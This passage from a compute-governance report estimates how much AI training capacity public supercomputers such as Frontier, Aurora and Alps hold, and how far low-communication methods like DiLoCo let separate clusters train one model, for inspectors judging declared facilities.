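Even the last factor is partly due to the chip. An H100 can reach about 82% of its listed peak on large matrices, compared with 65% for the MI250X, which accounts for a factor of 1.26. The remaining factor of 1 to 1.9 comes from the network, the batch size and immature software. This is a rough estimate of Frontier's efficiency penalty, since no purpose-built MI250X training cluster is available for comparison. The penalty is similar to those calculated earlier for inference fleets with fairly good networks.

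All three studies used dense models, so they did not test the traffic created by sending tokens to experts. DeepSeek-V3 allows a rough estimate for Frontier. On DeepSeek's H800s, moving tokens to their experts took about as long as the arithmetic. A Frontier die has a quarter of the H800's scale-out bandwidth, but at 32% utilisation it does arithmetic only about a sixth as fast. The transfers would therefore take roughly two thirds as long as the arithmetic, or up to 85% as long if the tokens were sent in 16-bit form. In both cases, the transfers would be short enough to overlap with the arithmetic.

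Frontier falls further behind newer machines when they train in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100's peak speed is twice as high in 8-bit as in 16-bit, while an MI250X is no faster. At 32% utilisation, Frontier does the pretraining work of about 12,000 H100s running in 16-bit, or about 6,700 running in 8-bit.

When Frontier entered service in 2022, its 16-bit peak was roughly twice that of the cluster OpenAI used for GPT-4. At the utilisation figures in the table, it could have trained Llama 3 405B in about three and a half to seven months. An inspector who exempted Frontier in 2022 for its scientific purpose would have exempted a machine large enough to train the leading models of the day. Frontier could still complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, Anthropic's proposed threshold for regulation, in one to two months.

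### Aurora, with almost three times the capacity

Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is a newer science machine with 63,744 Intel GPUs in 10,624 nodes. Allen, Anchell and colleagues (2025), in *Aurora*, measured about 420 teraFLOP/s per GPU in 16-bit matrix multiplication. The two dies of Frontier's MI250X together reach about 250. Multiplying these rates by each machine's number of GPUs gives Aurora 2.8 times Frontier's capacity.

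Supercomputer rankings show little of this capacity because they use a 64-bit benchmark called Linpack. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aurora reached 1.012 exaFLOP/s on standard Linpack and, with 9,500 nodes, 11.64 exaFLOP/s on a version that does most of its work in lower precision.

If Aurora trained at the second speed for 100 days without stopping, it would complete 10^26 FLOP, so its size gap would be about 10. The gap would be similar if Aurora achieved the same share of its measured matrix speed as Frontier did in Dash and colleagues' trillion-parameter test, and about 19 with the lowest share from the Frontier table. The reference run would take Aurora roughly three to five years.

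A training run of 10^26 FLOP, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, would take only about 100 to 190 days. In theory, a public science machine in production since January 2025 could therefore train a model of that scale.

It is less clear whether Aurora would keep running well enough. Goto and colleagues describe stalls in which a delay in one part of the network held up the whole calculation, and they changed the benchmark's communication method to limit the effect of such delays. Allen and colleagues say Aurora's failure rates are similar to those of recent large AI training clusters. They have automated much of the fault detection and repair, and they run a few randomly chosen tests before each job.

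Each node has eight 200 Gb/s network cards for six GPUs, which is generous, but the cards connect through the CPUs. In a test with four cards, data left CPU memory at 94.7 GB per second but GPU memory at only 35.9 GB per second. Training keeps its gradients and activations in GPU memory, so it might get much less bandwidth than the specifications suggest.

Ordinary AI software runs on Aurora. Argonne supports PyTorch and DeepSpeed, and Allen and colleagues ran BERT, an early language model, on 10,240 nodes as a benchmark. AuroraGPT is one of the 34 projects that received a major grant of computing time in Aurora's first year. Those grants also make a long secret run unlikely, since taking over the machine for six months would leave dozens of outside research teams without the time they had been promised.

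### Newer public machines

Public laboratories now buy many of the same chips as AI companies. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, ranks AMD and Nvidia about level in scientific machines, and both sell accelerators to AI developers. Their recent chips handle 8-bit and 4-bit numbers and are several times faster than Frontier's, so the main remaining limit is the number of chips.

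In October 2025, Nvidia and the US Department of Energy announced plans for two machines at Argonne, Equinox with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and Solstice with 100,000. The University of Texas planned a smaller machine, Horizon, with about 4,000. The table assumes 2.25 petaFLOP/s per GPU at 16-bit precision and twice that at 8-bit, with the same utilisation and goodput as in the earlier H100 estimates.

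| Machine | Blackwell GPUs announced | Size gap in 16-bit | Size gap in 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | about 4,000 | 36 | 20 |
| Equinox | 10,000 | 14 | 8 |
| Solstice | 100,000 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Horizon has about a tenth as many GPUs as Frontier but roughly the same gap. Solstice would close the gap. It could finish the reference run in about 82 days in 8-bit arithmetic, or 143 days in 16-bit, if its network is as good as a training cluster's.

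Solstice is best treated as planned capacity for now. Yarbrough (2026) reports in *Horizon Opens to Early Users* that Horizon opened to early users in November 2026. The Argonne machines, Equinox and Solstice, were probably not in service by then. Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, calls Oak Ridge's Lux the first live supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI programme. If the programme includes Equinox and Solstice, neither was in service by 20 November.

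Lux uses AMD's MI355X, a chip designed for AI. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports that Lux entered the November 2026 ranking in 14th place. To judge what Lux could train, an inspector would need to know how many GPUs it has.

When a machine's chip count is not available, its budget gives a rough upper limit on that count. The reference run needs about 82,000 Blackwell GPUs in 8-bit, or 143,000 in 16-bit. At an assumed $40,000 per GPU, including servers and network, the GPUs would cost $3.3 billion to $5.7 billion. Roach puts the deal for Lux and a second AMD machine at $1 billion. Kelly reports a contract of €387 million for Europe's next large AI machine, in Finland (*EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*, 2026). Neither contract would buy enough hardware, although a government might try to train across several sites.

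The Genesis Mission as a whole has more money. The total reported in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) could pay for a large enough cluster, but only if most of it went to hardware for a single machine.

The same money will also buy more training capacity with each generation of chips. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) describes Mission and Vision, two machines for Los Alamos that will use Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. An inspector would have to recalculate the capacity of each new science machine from its chip model and chip count, because Frontier and Solstice could have the same declaration even though their training capacity differs at least twentyfold.

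## Alps in Switzerland, where a shared supercomputer trained the Apertus model

Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano, has completed a full pretraining run, whereas the tests on Frontier were short. In 2025, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, used Alps to train Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong and how the team fixed it.

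### The machine and the run

Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 superchips, four to a node. Each superchip combines a CPU with a GPU that has the same 16-bit peak as an H100. The Slingshot network gives each GPU 200 Gb/s, or about 25 GB/s per petaFLOP/s of peak. That is half the ratio of an H100 with its own 400 Gb/s port, and well below Frontier's 65 GB/s.

Researchers from many fields share the machine. Climate modellers ran an Earth-system model on the same chips for *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (2025). CSCS divides the nodes into separate platforms for machine learning, weather and climate, and conventional simulation, but the boundaries between them exist only in software. Staff can move a node to another platform by changing its label and reconfiguring it, and they did this during the Apertus run to meet release deadlines. If CSCS declared one platform a climate machine,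 its staff could still move the nodes to machine learning without touching the hardware.

The training run started on 2,048 GPUs and moved to 4,096 after 4.4 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens. It took about three months and six million GPU-hours. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) estimates the compute at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice that of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining and a 150th of that of the reference run.

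Apertus is not a frontier model. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that it has been downloaded four million times but is still weak on key tasks. Its performance is weak evidence of what Alps can do, because the developers used far less compute than leading companies do and excluded data from websites that had opted out of AI crawling. The Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind the model, released version 1.5 in 2026.

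Apertus is a dense model, which suits a network like Slingshot. The engineers used tensor parallelism inside each four-GPU node, and pipeline and data parallelism between nodes. If one copy of the model occupied 32 GPUs, the smallest number in their scaling tests, each GPU held about 4.4 GB of gradients at two bytes per parameter. Sending twice that amount over a 200 Gb/s link takes about 0.35 seconds, compared with 5.7 seconds for a whole training step. A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 would be harder to train on Alps. Each Alps GPU has half the scale-out bandwidth of DeepSeek's H800s, so moving tokens to their experts would take about twice as long as the 8-bit arithmetic and could double the training time.

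### What failed, and the repairs

In the early runs, training speed varied widely between jobs with the same settings. Coles and colleagues traced most of the variation to the software and storage that connect thousands of chips, and very little to the model.

Communication between GPUs slowed as the engineers added nodes. The network software was sending some small control requests in the same traffic class as ordinary data, so they got stuck behind that data when the network was busy. The engineers worked with the suppliers to change the software to use a separate class for these requests. They also found that mismatched versions of two communication libraries made exchanges unstable and restarts slow, so they settled on a tested combination.

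Nodes also crashed frequently during long jobs because of a race condition in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A race condition is an error that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. Linux developers had fixed the bug in 2022, but the newest kernel that CSCS had validated for Alps still contained it. The engineers put a corrected copy of the faulty function into Nvidia's driver instead of waiting for a new kernel.

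Other jobs ran out of GPU memory for no obvious reason. Linux keeps recently used files in spare memory, and on a GH200 it treats the GPU's HBM as one pool with the processor's memory. It was leaving files in the HBM, and a defect prevented it from removing them when training needed the space. CSCS started clearing these files before each job and rejecting any node where a job could not claim at least 90% of the GPU memory. Files could still build up during a long job until Nvidia corrected the driver.

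Some jobs crashed as they started, and large ones almost always did. The cause was a random fault in an Nvidia compiler that prepares code for the GPU at start-up. Rare faults become common when thousands of chips must all start correctly. In later work on Apertus, an error with a 0.6% chance at small scale had a 78% chance on 256 nodes, about what one would expect if each node independently had a 0.6% chance of the error. The engineers replaced the faulty compiler in their own software package and later moved to a release in which Nvidia had fixed the fault.

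After these repairs, interference on the shared file system was the main remaining cause of uneven speed. Other users' jobs slowed the reading of training data, and Apertus's own processes competed for the same files. The engineers moved the 63 TB of training data to solid-state drives and sent checkpoints to hard disks, which handle large continuous writes well. The problem partly returned when they trained a smaller Apertus model with 8 billion parameters, because it processed tokens and therefore read data faster, even on fewer nodes.

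After this work, the run was stable. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report no major spikes in the model's error and only one invalid result, which they attribute to a hardware fault and corrected by returning to an earlier checkpoint.

### How often to save a checkpoint

Frequent checkpoints cost time, while rare ones mean losing more work in each crash. Suppose each save delays training by a time δ, the job saves at intervals of τ, and failures occur every M on average. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, so the share of time lost is roughly

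δ/τ + τ/(2M)

The Young–Daly formula, τ = √(2δM), gives the time between checkpoints that minimizes the total time lost to saving them and to redoing work after failures. Here δ is the time one save takes and M is the average time between failures. The Apertus team used the formula to choose a checkpoint every 250 steps, when each save took a few seconds and failures were a few hours apart.

If a save took five seconds and failures came every three hours, the formula would give an interval of about five and a half minutes and a loss of 3%. But the 250 steps between saves took about 24 minutes, which would raise the loss to about 7%. Perhaps the team's exact inputs were different. Training also slowed a little while each checkpoint was written in the background, and saving four times as often would have put more load on the shared disks.

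A failure every three hours on 4,096 GPUs would be about four times Meta's rate per chip during the Llama 3 run. If all 10,752 chips in Alps worked on one job and failed at that rate, the job would stop about every 70 minutes. Saving progress every three or four minutes would still keep the loss to about 5%, plus restart time, so failures alone would not prevent a run on the whole machine.

Jobs on scientific machines are also interrupted because schedulers limit how long one user can hold the nodes. CSCS extended the limit to 48 hours for large jobs. Each Apertus job queued the next one and saved a final checkpoint a few minutes before its time ran out. CSCS kept spare nodes so that the next job could start even if some hardware had failed.

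### The efficiency penalty

With 4,096 GPUs in use, each processed 723 tokens per second. At six FLOP per parameter per token, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 304 teraFLOP/s per GPU to run at that speed, or 31% of the listed peak. The team's own FLOP count includes some attention calculations that this estimate omits, and would put utilisation at 33%. A purpose-built cluster reaches 40%, about 1.3 times the 31% estimated for Alps during steady running.

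Scaling tests suggest that most of the difference comes from using more GPUs. With the batch fixed at 16.8 million tokens, each GPU worked 80% as fast in a group of 4,096 as in a group of 32. The smaller group must therefore have reached about 38% of peak, nearly as high as the purpose-built baseline. The network did not cause all of this slowdown. As on Frontier, splitting a fixed batch among more copies of the model (here 128, with 32 sequences each) leaves each pipeline idle for a larger share of the time, and the same would happen on a training cluster.

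Power also limited the speed. CSCS capped each superchip at 660 watts for its CPU and GPU together, whereas the GPU alone in an ordinary H100 server can draw 700 watts. The engineers recovered some speed by shifting power from the GPU's memory to its cores.

The Apertus team's tuning made a large difference. Singh and colleagues' own software reached 27% of peak on 4,096 Alps GPUs and 23% on 6,144, or about 20% and 18% excluding repeated work. The Apertus team achieved about 1.5 times that utilisation on the same number of chips, though with a different model.

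The engineers tried 8-bit arithmetic partway through training the smaller model, and speed rose by 26%. After 300 billion tokens the model's error increased sharply, so they returned to an earlier checkpoint and to 16-bit numbers. In separate research, they later made 8-bit training more stable by changing the model's design, so the setback came from the design and not from the machine.

The penalty for the whole campaign is harder to calculate because the published total of six million GPU-hours leaves out failures, downtime and early performance problems. Processing 15 trillion tokens at 723 tokens per second per GPU would take 5.8 million GPU-hours, nearly all of that total. Elapsed time is a better guide, so the table compares each period with a purpose-built cluster at 40% utilisation and, except in the first row, 90% goodput.

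| Period | Share of peak used for training | Efficiency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steady running on 4,096 GPUs | 31% | 1.3 |
| The three-month production run | about 26% | about 1.4 |
| The team's estimate for a repeat: 90 days on 4,096 GPUs | 20% | 1.8 |
| March to early August 2025, both models, if 4,096 GPUs had been set aside throughout | 13% | 2.8 |

The second row assumes that the run moved from 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs exactly once. At full speed it would then have taken 76 days, about 83% of three months. The team expects a repeat to be less efficient than this, which is odd, but "three months" is rounded and their estimate may include a safety margin. The last row is an upper limit because the run had only 2,048 GPUs for part of that time.

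Even 2.8 is small compared with the size gap. If all of Alps trained at 31% utilisation, its size gap would be 39 with 90% goodput, or about 55 with the 65% goodput implied by the team's estimate for a repeat run. Both are in the same range as Frontier's size gap. Alps could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about 40 to 55 days if the whole machine sustained that utilisation, but nobody has shown that it can.

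Better algorithms can also make up for an inefficient machine. In tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, the Apertus design matched a standard design with 30 to 40% fewer tokens. The same saving in a full run would more than offset the steady-running penalty.

### What a second run would not have to repeat

Much of the work of converting Alps to train AI models only had to be done once. Corrected versions of the network library, driver and compiler are now available to any site with similar hardware, and CSCS has made many of its own changes part of its normal service. The conversion mostly required skilled labour and time. CSCS had been noting what machine-learning users lacked since 2023, the project's preparations began in 2024, and the core of the campaign took about eight months. Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray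 EX*, point out that public computing centres have tighter limits on staff and money than leading commercial ones. A government that wanted to move faster could assign more engineers.

Faulty nodes are a recurring problem. Schuppli and colleagues describe a tool that checks temperature, free memory and network speed just before a job starts, then removes suspect nodes or cancels the job. Some other problems would change with the next project, because every software update can introduce another mismatch and a new model may strain a different part of the system, as the smaller Apertus model did with storage. New chips also bring new faults. Several of the worst problems on Alps came from the GH200's shared memory, which older machines do not have.

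Outside events also delayed the work. A storm interrupted the supply of lake water that cools Alps, and at times other high-priority projects used most of the machine.

### What other people noticed

Before training began, the team converted its text into tokens. This took about 60 node-hours, a tiny part of the campaign, but it put so much load on the shared storage that other users temporarily had less access to their files. CSCS had to coordinate with the people running the conversion.

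Project members used CSCS's computers and its 400 Gb/s internet connection to contact huge numbers of websites, partly to check whether the owners had opted out of AI crawling. Internet providers received so many requests that their systems raised alerts for a suspected attack. If the providers had blocked CSCS's addresses, unrelated scientific projects would have lost access to outside services. CSCS has since changed its procedures and monitoring.

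Many people also knew about the run because they worked on it. The technical report lists about 100 contributors from ten institutions, including a law firm, with 16 of them under infrastructure. Engineers from Nvidia and HPE helped find the faults. Screens around the CSCS offices showed the training progress against the deadline.

Apertus shows that a large run on a shared machine can affect many outsiders. It used at most 38% of the GH200s in Alps, and a run on all of them would displace every other project that needs those chips, as a long run on Aurora would. Apertus was a public project, so it doesn't show how well an operator could keep a run secret.

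### What sharing a network costs

*Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) measured how much training jobs slow one another down on four European supercomputers, including Alps. The benchmark sends the same kinds of messages as real training but replaces the arithmetic with timed pauses. Jobs ran alone and side by side, both on reserved parts of each machine and in the normal queue with other users' work.

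| Machine | Training job | Effect of sharing the network |
|---|---|---|
| Alps | Llama 3 70B, split by the same three methods as Apertus | No significant slowdown |
| Alps | Mixture-of-experts model on 512 GPUs | A few runs slowed by 10% or more, all in the normal queue |
| JUPITER, Germany | Llama 3 70B, split by the same three methods | About 15% on average, or 5% with nodes grouped by switch |
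| Leonardo, Italy | Mixture-of-experts model on about 1,000 GPUs, normal queue | Average slowdown of up to 65% |

The first row is the closest match to Apertus and suggests that sharing the network slowed the project very little once the control-traffic fault was fixed. Shared storage was the bigger problem. The Leonardo result shows that sharing can considerably slow a mixture-of-experts model. The scheduler on Leonardo had spread the job over more than ten groups of nodes, and the slowdown did not appear when the job stayed within three.

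The benchmark probably exaggerates the effect for most jobs. On one node of LUMI, the fourth machine, a real training program took about 2.5 times as long as the benchmark, so real jobs spend a smaller share of their time communicating. But Raffi and colleagues reserved only 1,320 GPUs on Alps, and a run on the whole machine would send far more traffic between groups.

A machine with a single user would avoid interference from other people's jobs, and its owner could choose the kernel, drivers and storage layout for training alone. Its speed would still vary. Singh and colleagues saw large variations in speed on Alps even when they had reserved the whole system, and they suspected network congestion or slow storage. No other users would be there to complain about slow files or lost computing time, so an inspector would need direct evidence of what the machine was running.

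## Training across separate clusters with little communication

Alps, Frontier and many inference sites are each too small for the reference run. An owner of several sites could try to train one model across all of them, but the links between sites are usually far slower than the links within each site. Some inference fleets also have slow links within a single building. In the earlier example, links of 1 Gb/s per GPU between copies of the model made ordinary training 22 times as expensive.

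Low-communication training avoids most of that lost time by having groups of chips train separately and combine their results only occasionally, but the model usually learns a little less from the same amount of computation. The efficiency penalty should include this loss as well as lost time, because a developer needs extra chip-hours to make up for it.

### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the best-known method, whose name is short for "distributed low-communication". Every group starts a round with the same weights, θ, and its own share of the data. Group i trains in the ordinary way for H steps without contacting the others and ends up with weights θᵢ. It then works out how far its weights have moved:

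Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

The groups average these differences. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, treats the average as a gradient and uses it to update θ. Every group then copies the new θ and starts the next round.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two groups move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so simple averaging would set the weight to 0.92. Douillard and colleagues got better results from an outer optimizer with momentum, which also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds.

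Tests of the method used models of up to 400 million parameters. With eight groups and 500 steps between exchanges, a model with 150 million parameters reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training on the same amount of data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges instead of 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

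### Traffic for the reference model

If the groups combine their differences with an efficient all-reduce, each one sends its data nearly twice. Its average traffic is then

traffic = 2 × parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ (H × seconds per step)

The table applies this to the reference model, with 2 trillion parameters, two bytes per parameter, 10 seconds of arithmetic per step and 288 GPUs per copy. The last column assumes that training stops during each exchange.

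| Steps between exchanges (H) | Average traffic per copy | Average traffic per GPU | Running time at 1 Gb/s per GPU, relative to arithmetic alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 6,400 Gb/s | 22 Gb/s | 23 |
| 30 | 213 Gb/s | 0.74 Gb/s | 1.7 |
| 100 | 64 Gb/s | 0.22 Gb/s | 1.2 |
| 500 | 13 Gb/s | 0.04 Gb/s | 1.04 |

As with gradients, copies at the same site can combine their differences before sending anything off-site. With 100 steps between exchanges, an island of 24,576 GPUs would therefore need the same 64 Gb/s as a single copy, which one 100 Gb/s link could carry. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) reports a similar reduction in a test of DiLoCo against a traffic monitor.

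The original method sends everything in one burst while the chips wait. The 2026 paper *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* still describes this exchange as bandwidth-heavy and easily disrupted by slow groups. Google's Streaming DiLoCo spreads out the traffic by dividing the weights into fragments and sending them in turn while training continues. Developers can also send each difference as a 4-bit number, which cuts the traffic in the table by a factor of four.

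### Training runs over the internet

INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, was the first of these runs to reach 10 billion parameters. Its developer, Prime Intellect, reported utilisation of 36 to 41%, about the same as the 40% assumed here for a purpose-built cluster. The table compares it with two larger runs, using figures from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). Compute is calculated as six FLOP per parameter per token.

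| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Approximate compute | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Steps between exchanges | 100 | 1, heavily compressed | 30 |
| Share of time spent computing | 82% | Not reported | 94.5% |
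| Score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test | 32.7% | 24.2% | 67.1% |

INTELLECT-1 trained on up to 14 servers with eight H100s each. The servers computed for about 38 minutes and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging 8-bit differences, which implies a link of roughly 0.3 Gb/s per server. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a smaller model trained on twice as many tokens, scored 41.7% on the same test. Consilience, from Nous Research, scored no better than random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test. It used a different method, which communicates at every step but sends only the most important changes.

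Covenant-72B is the largest of the three. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s, trained for 20 minutes per round. They then sent only the largest 1.6% of the differences, rounded to 2 bits. Each participant saved what it left out and added it to later updates. Lidin and colleagues report that exchanges took 70 seconds on average, with each node limited to 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads.

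Those numbers are hard to reconcile. At the stated compression, one participant's update is about 2 GB, so downloading 20 of them at 500 Mb/s would take more than ten minutes. The bandwidth limits may apply to each GPU instead of each eight-GPU participant. If they apply to each participant, participants would spend closer to 60% of their time computing.

Time spent computing is also a poor measure of how hard the chips worked. The batch size implies that each B200 ran at about 24% of its 16-bit peak during the 20-minute window. Some participants may have finished early and waited.

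The finished model performed fairly well. It beat K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in a single cluster on 1.4 trillion tokens, on three of seven tests. It also roughly matched Llama 2 70B on MMLU with about half the tokens, though training data have improved since Llama 2 came out in 2023. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of low-communication training, because nobody trained the same model with and without it.

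### How much quality the model loses

Charles, Teston and colleagues did make that comparison in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). They trained models of nine sizes with ordinary data parallelism and with DiLoCo, which synchronized every 30 steps. They tuned each method's settings separately for all but the two largest sizes, and compared the results by loss, the error that training tries to reduce.

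Their results also allow an estimate of the extra compute needed to make up the difference. In their fit, loss is proportional to model size raised to the power −0.095. They train larger models on proportionally more tokens, so compute grows with the square of model size.

| Parameters | Groups | Loss relative to ordinary training | Compute needed to make up the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 8 | 3.9% higher | 2.2 times |
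| 550 million | 8 | 1.7% higher | 1.4 times |
| 2.4 billion | 8 | 1.1% higher | 1.25 times |
| 10 billion | 4 | 0.3% higher | 1.06 times |
| 10 billion | 2 | 0.2% lower | None |

The loss in quality shrinks as models get larger and increases with the number of groups. A developer connecting a few large sites might therefore lose almost no quality, while one connecting hundreds of small groups could lose a lot. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the same data to estimate a penalty of 1.5 for eight groups and extrapolates to about 6 for 10,000. The estimate for 10,000 groups may be too high for a frontier model because it ignores the improvement with model size, but nobody has tested anywhere near that many groups.

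Charles and colleagues also simulated how much bandwidth different models would need. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, spending 95% of training time on computation would require 324 Gb/s between sites with ordinary training, 34 Gb/s with exchanges every 100 steps, and 13 Gb/s with exchanges every 300 steps.

Communicating less often can improve efficiency on the inference hardware described earlier, despite the loss in quality. The reference run needs about 71 pods of Google's TPU 8i. With 1 Gb/s per chip between pods, ordinary training had an efficiency penalty of a factor of about 7. Exchanging every 100 steps would reduce the delay to about 6%, but Epoch AI's extrapolation gives a quality loss of a factor of about 2.3 for 71 groups. The total penalty would be a factor of around 2.4.

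### Google's version tolerates failures and part-time chips

In ordinary DiLoCo, one slow or broken group still holds up all the others at the end of a round. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence. A central program running on ordinary processors collects weights from whichever groups are ready, combines them with more emphasis on groups that have processed more data, and sends back the result. A group that fails can rejoin later with the current weights.

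In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, ordinary training with automatic resizing had a goodput of 58%, and the new method with eight groups had 88%. In real training runs with eight groups, models of up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. Mixture-of-experts models gave similar results, although the largest used only 3.8 billion parameters per token.

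Two other experiments are directly relevant to inference fleets. In one, extra groups joined and left during training to imitate chips that are free at night. When the number of groups rose from 4 to 16 during these periods, training took 38% less time with no clear loss of quality. Ordinary training with the same extra chips took only 20% less time. In the other, two generations of TPU trained a model together, even though the slowest groups were 18% behind the fastest. An operator could therefore add spare serving capacity to a run without waiting for matching chips.

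Google DeepMind (2026) also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions connected at 2 to 5 Gb/s. In the paper's experiments, each part of the weights is exchanged every 24 steps. On that schedule, with 10-second steps, the reference model would need about 270 Gb/s per site. That is far more than a home internet connection provides, but a large data centre could easily buy it.

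### Joining Snellius, LUMI and Frontier

Public supercomputers also have fast internal networks but slow links between them. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch et al., October 2026) describes training one model across Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in Tennessee, which are up to 7,400 km apart. The model had only 0.6 billion parameters. The three-site run used four H100s on Snellius and eight MI250X dies on each of the other machines, a tiny fraction of the sites' hardware.

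After 20,000 steps, the three-site run had a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a run on Snellius alone. By the conversion used above, closing that gap would take about 3.5 times the compute, although the conversion is rough because the model and tokeniser are different. This is far worse than Charles and colleagues would predict for three groups. Palanciyan and colleagues deliberately kept the batch size and number of steps the same as in the single-site run, whereas Charles and colleagues chose settings that suited DiLoCo. The result may even overstate how well three-site training works, because LUMI and Frontier dropped out partway through and Snellius finished alone.

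Bandwidth was a manageable problem. In a separate test with two jobs on LUMI, exchanging and saving the weights took about 110 seconds regardless of how long each round lasted, so its share of the time fell from 32% with 100 steps per round to 5.7% with 1,000. Differences in chip speed wasted more time at first. With equal amounts of work, the H100s sat idle for 75% of each round waiting for the slower chips. Giving the H100s more data per step cut their idle time to 8%.

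The sites' rules caused other difficulties. Frontier ends jobs after 24 hours, and LUMI's standard queue ends them after 48 hours. Frontier's nodes reach the internet only through a proxy that closes long-lived connections, so the team had to write another way to exchange weights. Each site also has its own queue, and none can start a job on demand. Palanciyan and colleagues project that a run of 100 billion tokens on LUMI and Snellius would take 1.1 days with no queues, or 2.3 days if the job waited 40 hours in Snellius's queue.

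Their system handled sites leaving during training well. A coordinator assigned each site a small portion of the training data at a time and reclaimed it if the site stopped responding. Sites left four times in a run of almost 24 hours, but only 1.2% of the data had to be returned to the pool, and no data were lost or used twice.

A government that controlled all three machines could order changes to their queue limits and network rules. But Frontier has a size gap of at least 28, so it would still need many partners of its own size to finish the reference run in 100 days.

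### Companies with their own fibre

Large companies can make the links between sites fast enough for ordinary training. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, reported that Google had trained Gemini 1 Ultra across several data centres and was expanding a group of four sites in Iowa and Nebraska. Three of the sites were about 15 miles apart and the fourth was about 50 miles away, with high-bandwidth fibre between them. Microsoft and OpenAI planned to connect very large campuses across the United States.

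For the reference model, ordinary training would need about 6.4 terabits per second at each site, which takes dedicated fibre.

Patel and colleagues calculate that light in fibre takes 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, and they expect this delay to be hard to overcome in standard training. It would severely slow tensor parallelism, but it is less than half a percent of a 10-second step, so it should hardly matter if only summed gradients cross the country. Having to wait for the slowest site is a more serious problem. Patel and colleagues cite a ByteDance run in which a few slow chips gradually reduced utilisation from 40% to 30%.

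Much larger networks of sites may be possible. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a study by Sevilla and Troynikov that found it feasible to join 23 large data centres, drawing 10 gigawatts in total, with 4,800 km of fibre. For companies that can build such networks, the distance between two declared inference sites is weak evidence that the sites cannot train a model together.

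### Each group usually needs a full copy of the model

DiLoCo reduces traffic between copies of a model, but each group of chips must still hold a whole copy and its training state. Covenant-72B's training state is about 1.2 TB, which fits on eight B200s, but the reference model needs 32 TB. A server with eight H100s has enough memory to train a model with at most 40 billion parameters, so a fleet of isolated servers like this could not use DiLoCo to train a frontier-sized model.

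Rack-scale systems weaken this barrier because a rack of 72 GB300s has about 20 TB of HBM, enough for the training state of a model with roughly a trillion parameters. The same racks let an operator serve large models without a back-end network. The reference run would take about 1,100 racks of Blackwell GPUs in 8-bit arithmetic. If each rack were a separate group, the quality loss would be about 4, based on Epoch AI's extrapolation. That is a heavy penalty, but much lower than the 22 estimated for ordinary training over 1 Gb/s links.

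Some developers split a single copy of a model across poorly connected machines. Pluralis used pipeline parallelism to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model over the internet on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. Epoch AI reports that an earlier Pluralis method compressed activations by up to 100 times. It also points out that widening a model increases its arithmetic faster than its activation traffic, so larger models need less communication per unit of computation. Still, the reference model is more than 250 times the size of the Pluralis model, and machines that share a copy must exchange data during every training step.

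### The dispute over scale

Epoch AI expects bandwidth to be a smaller obstacle than the number of chips. In December 2025, it estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading models. The compute used in these runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, so at those rates they would take around five and a half years to catch up. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak capacity. A network as valuable as Bitcoin's could perform about 3 × 10^27, but it would need about $30 billion of hardware.

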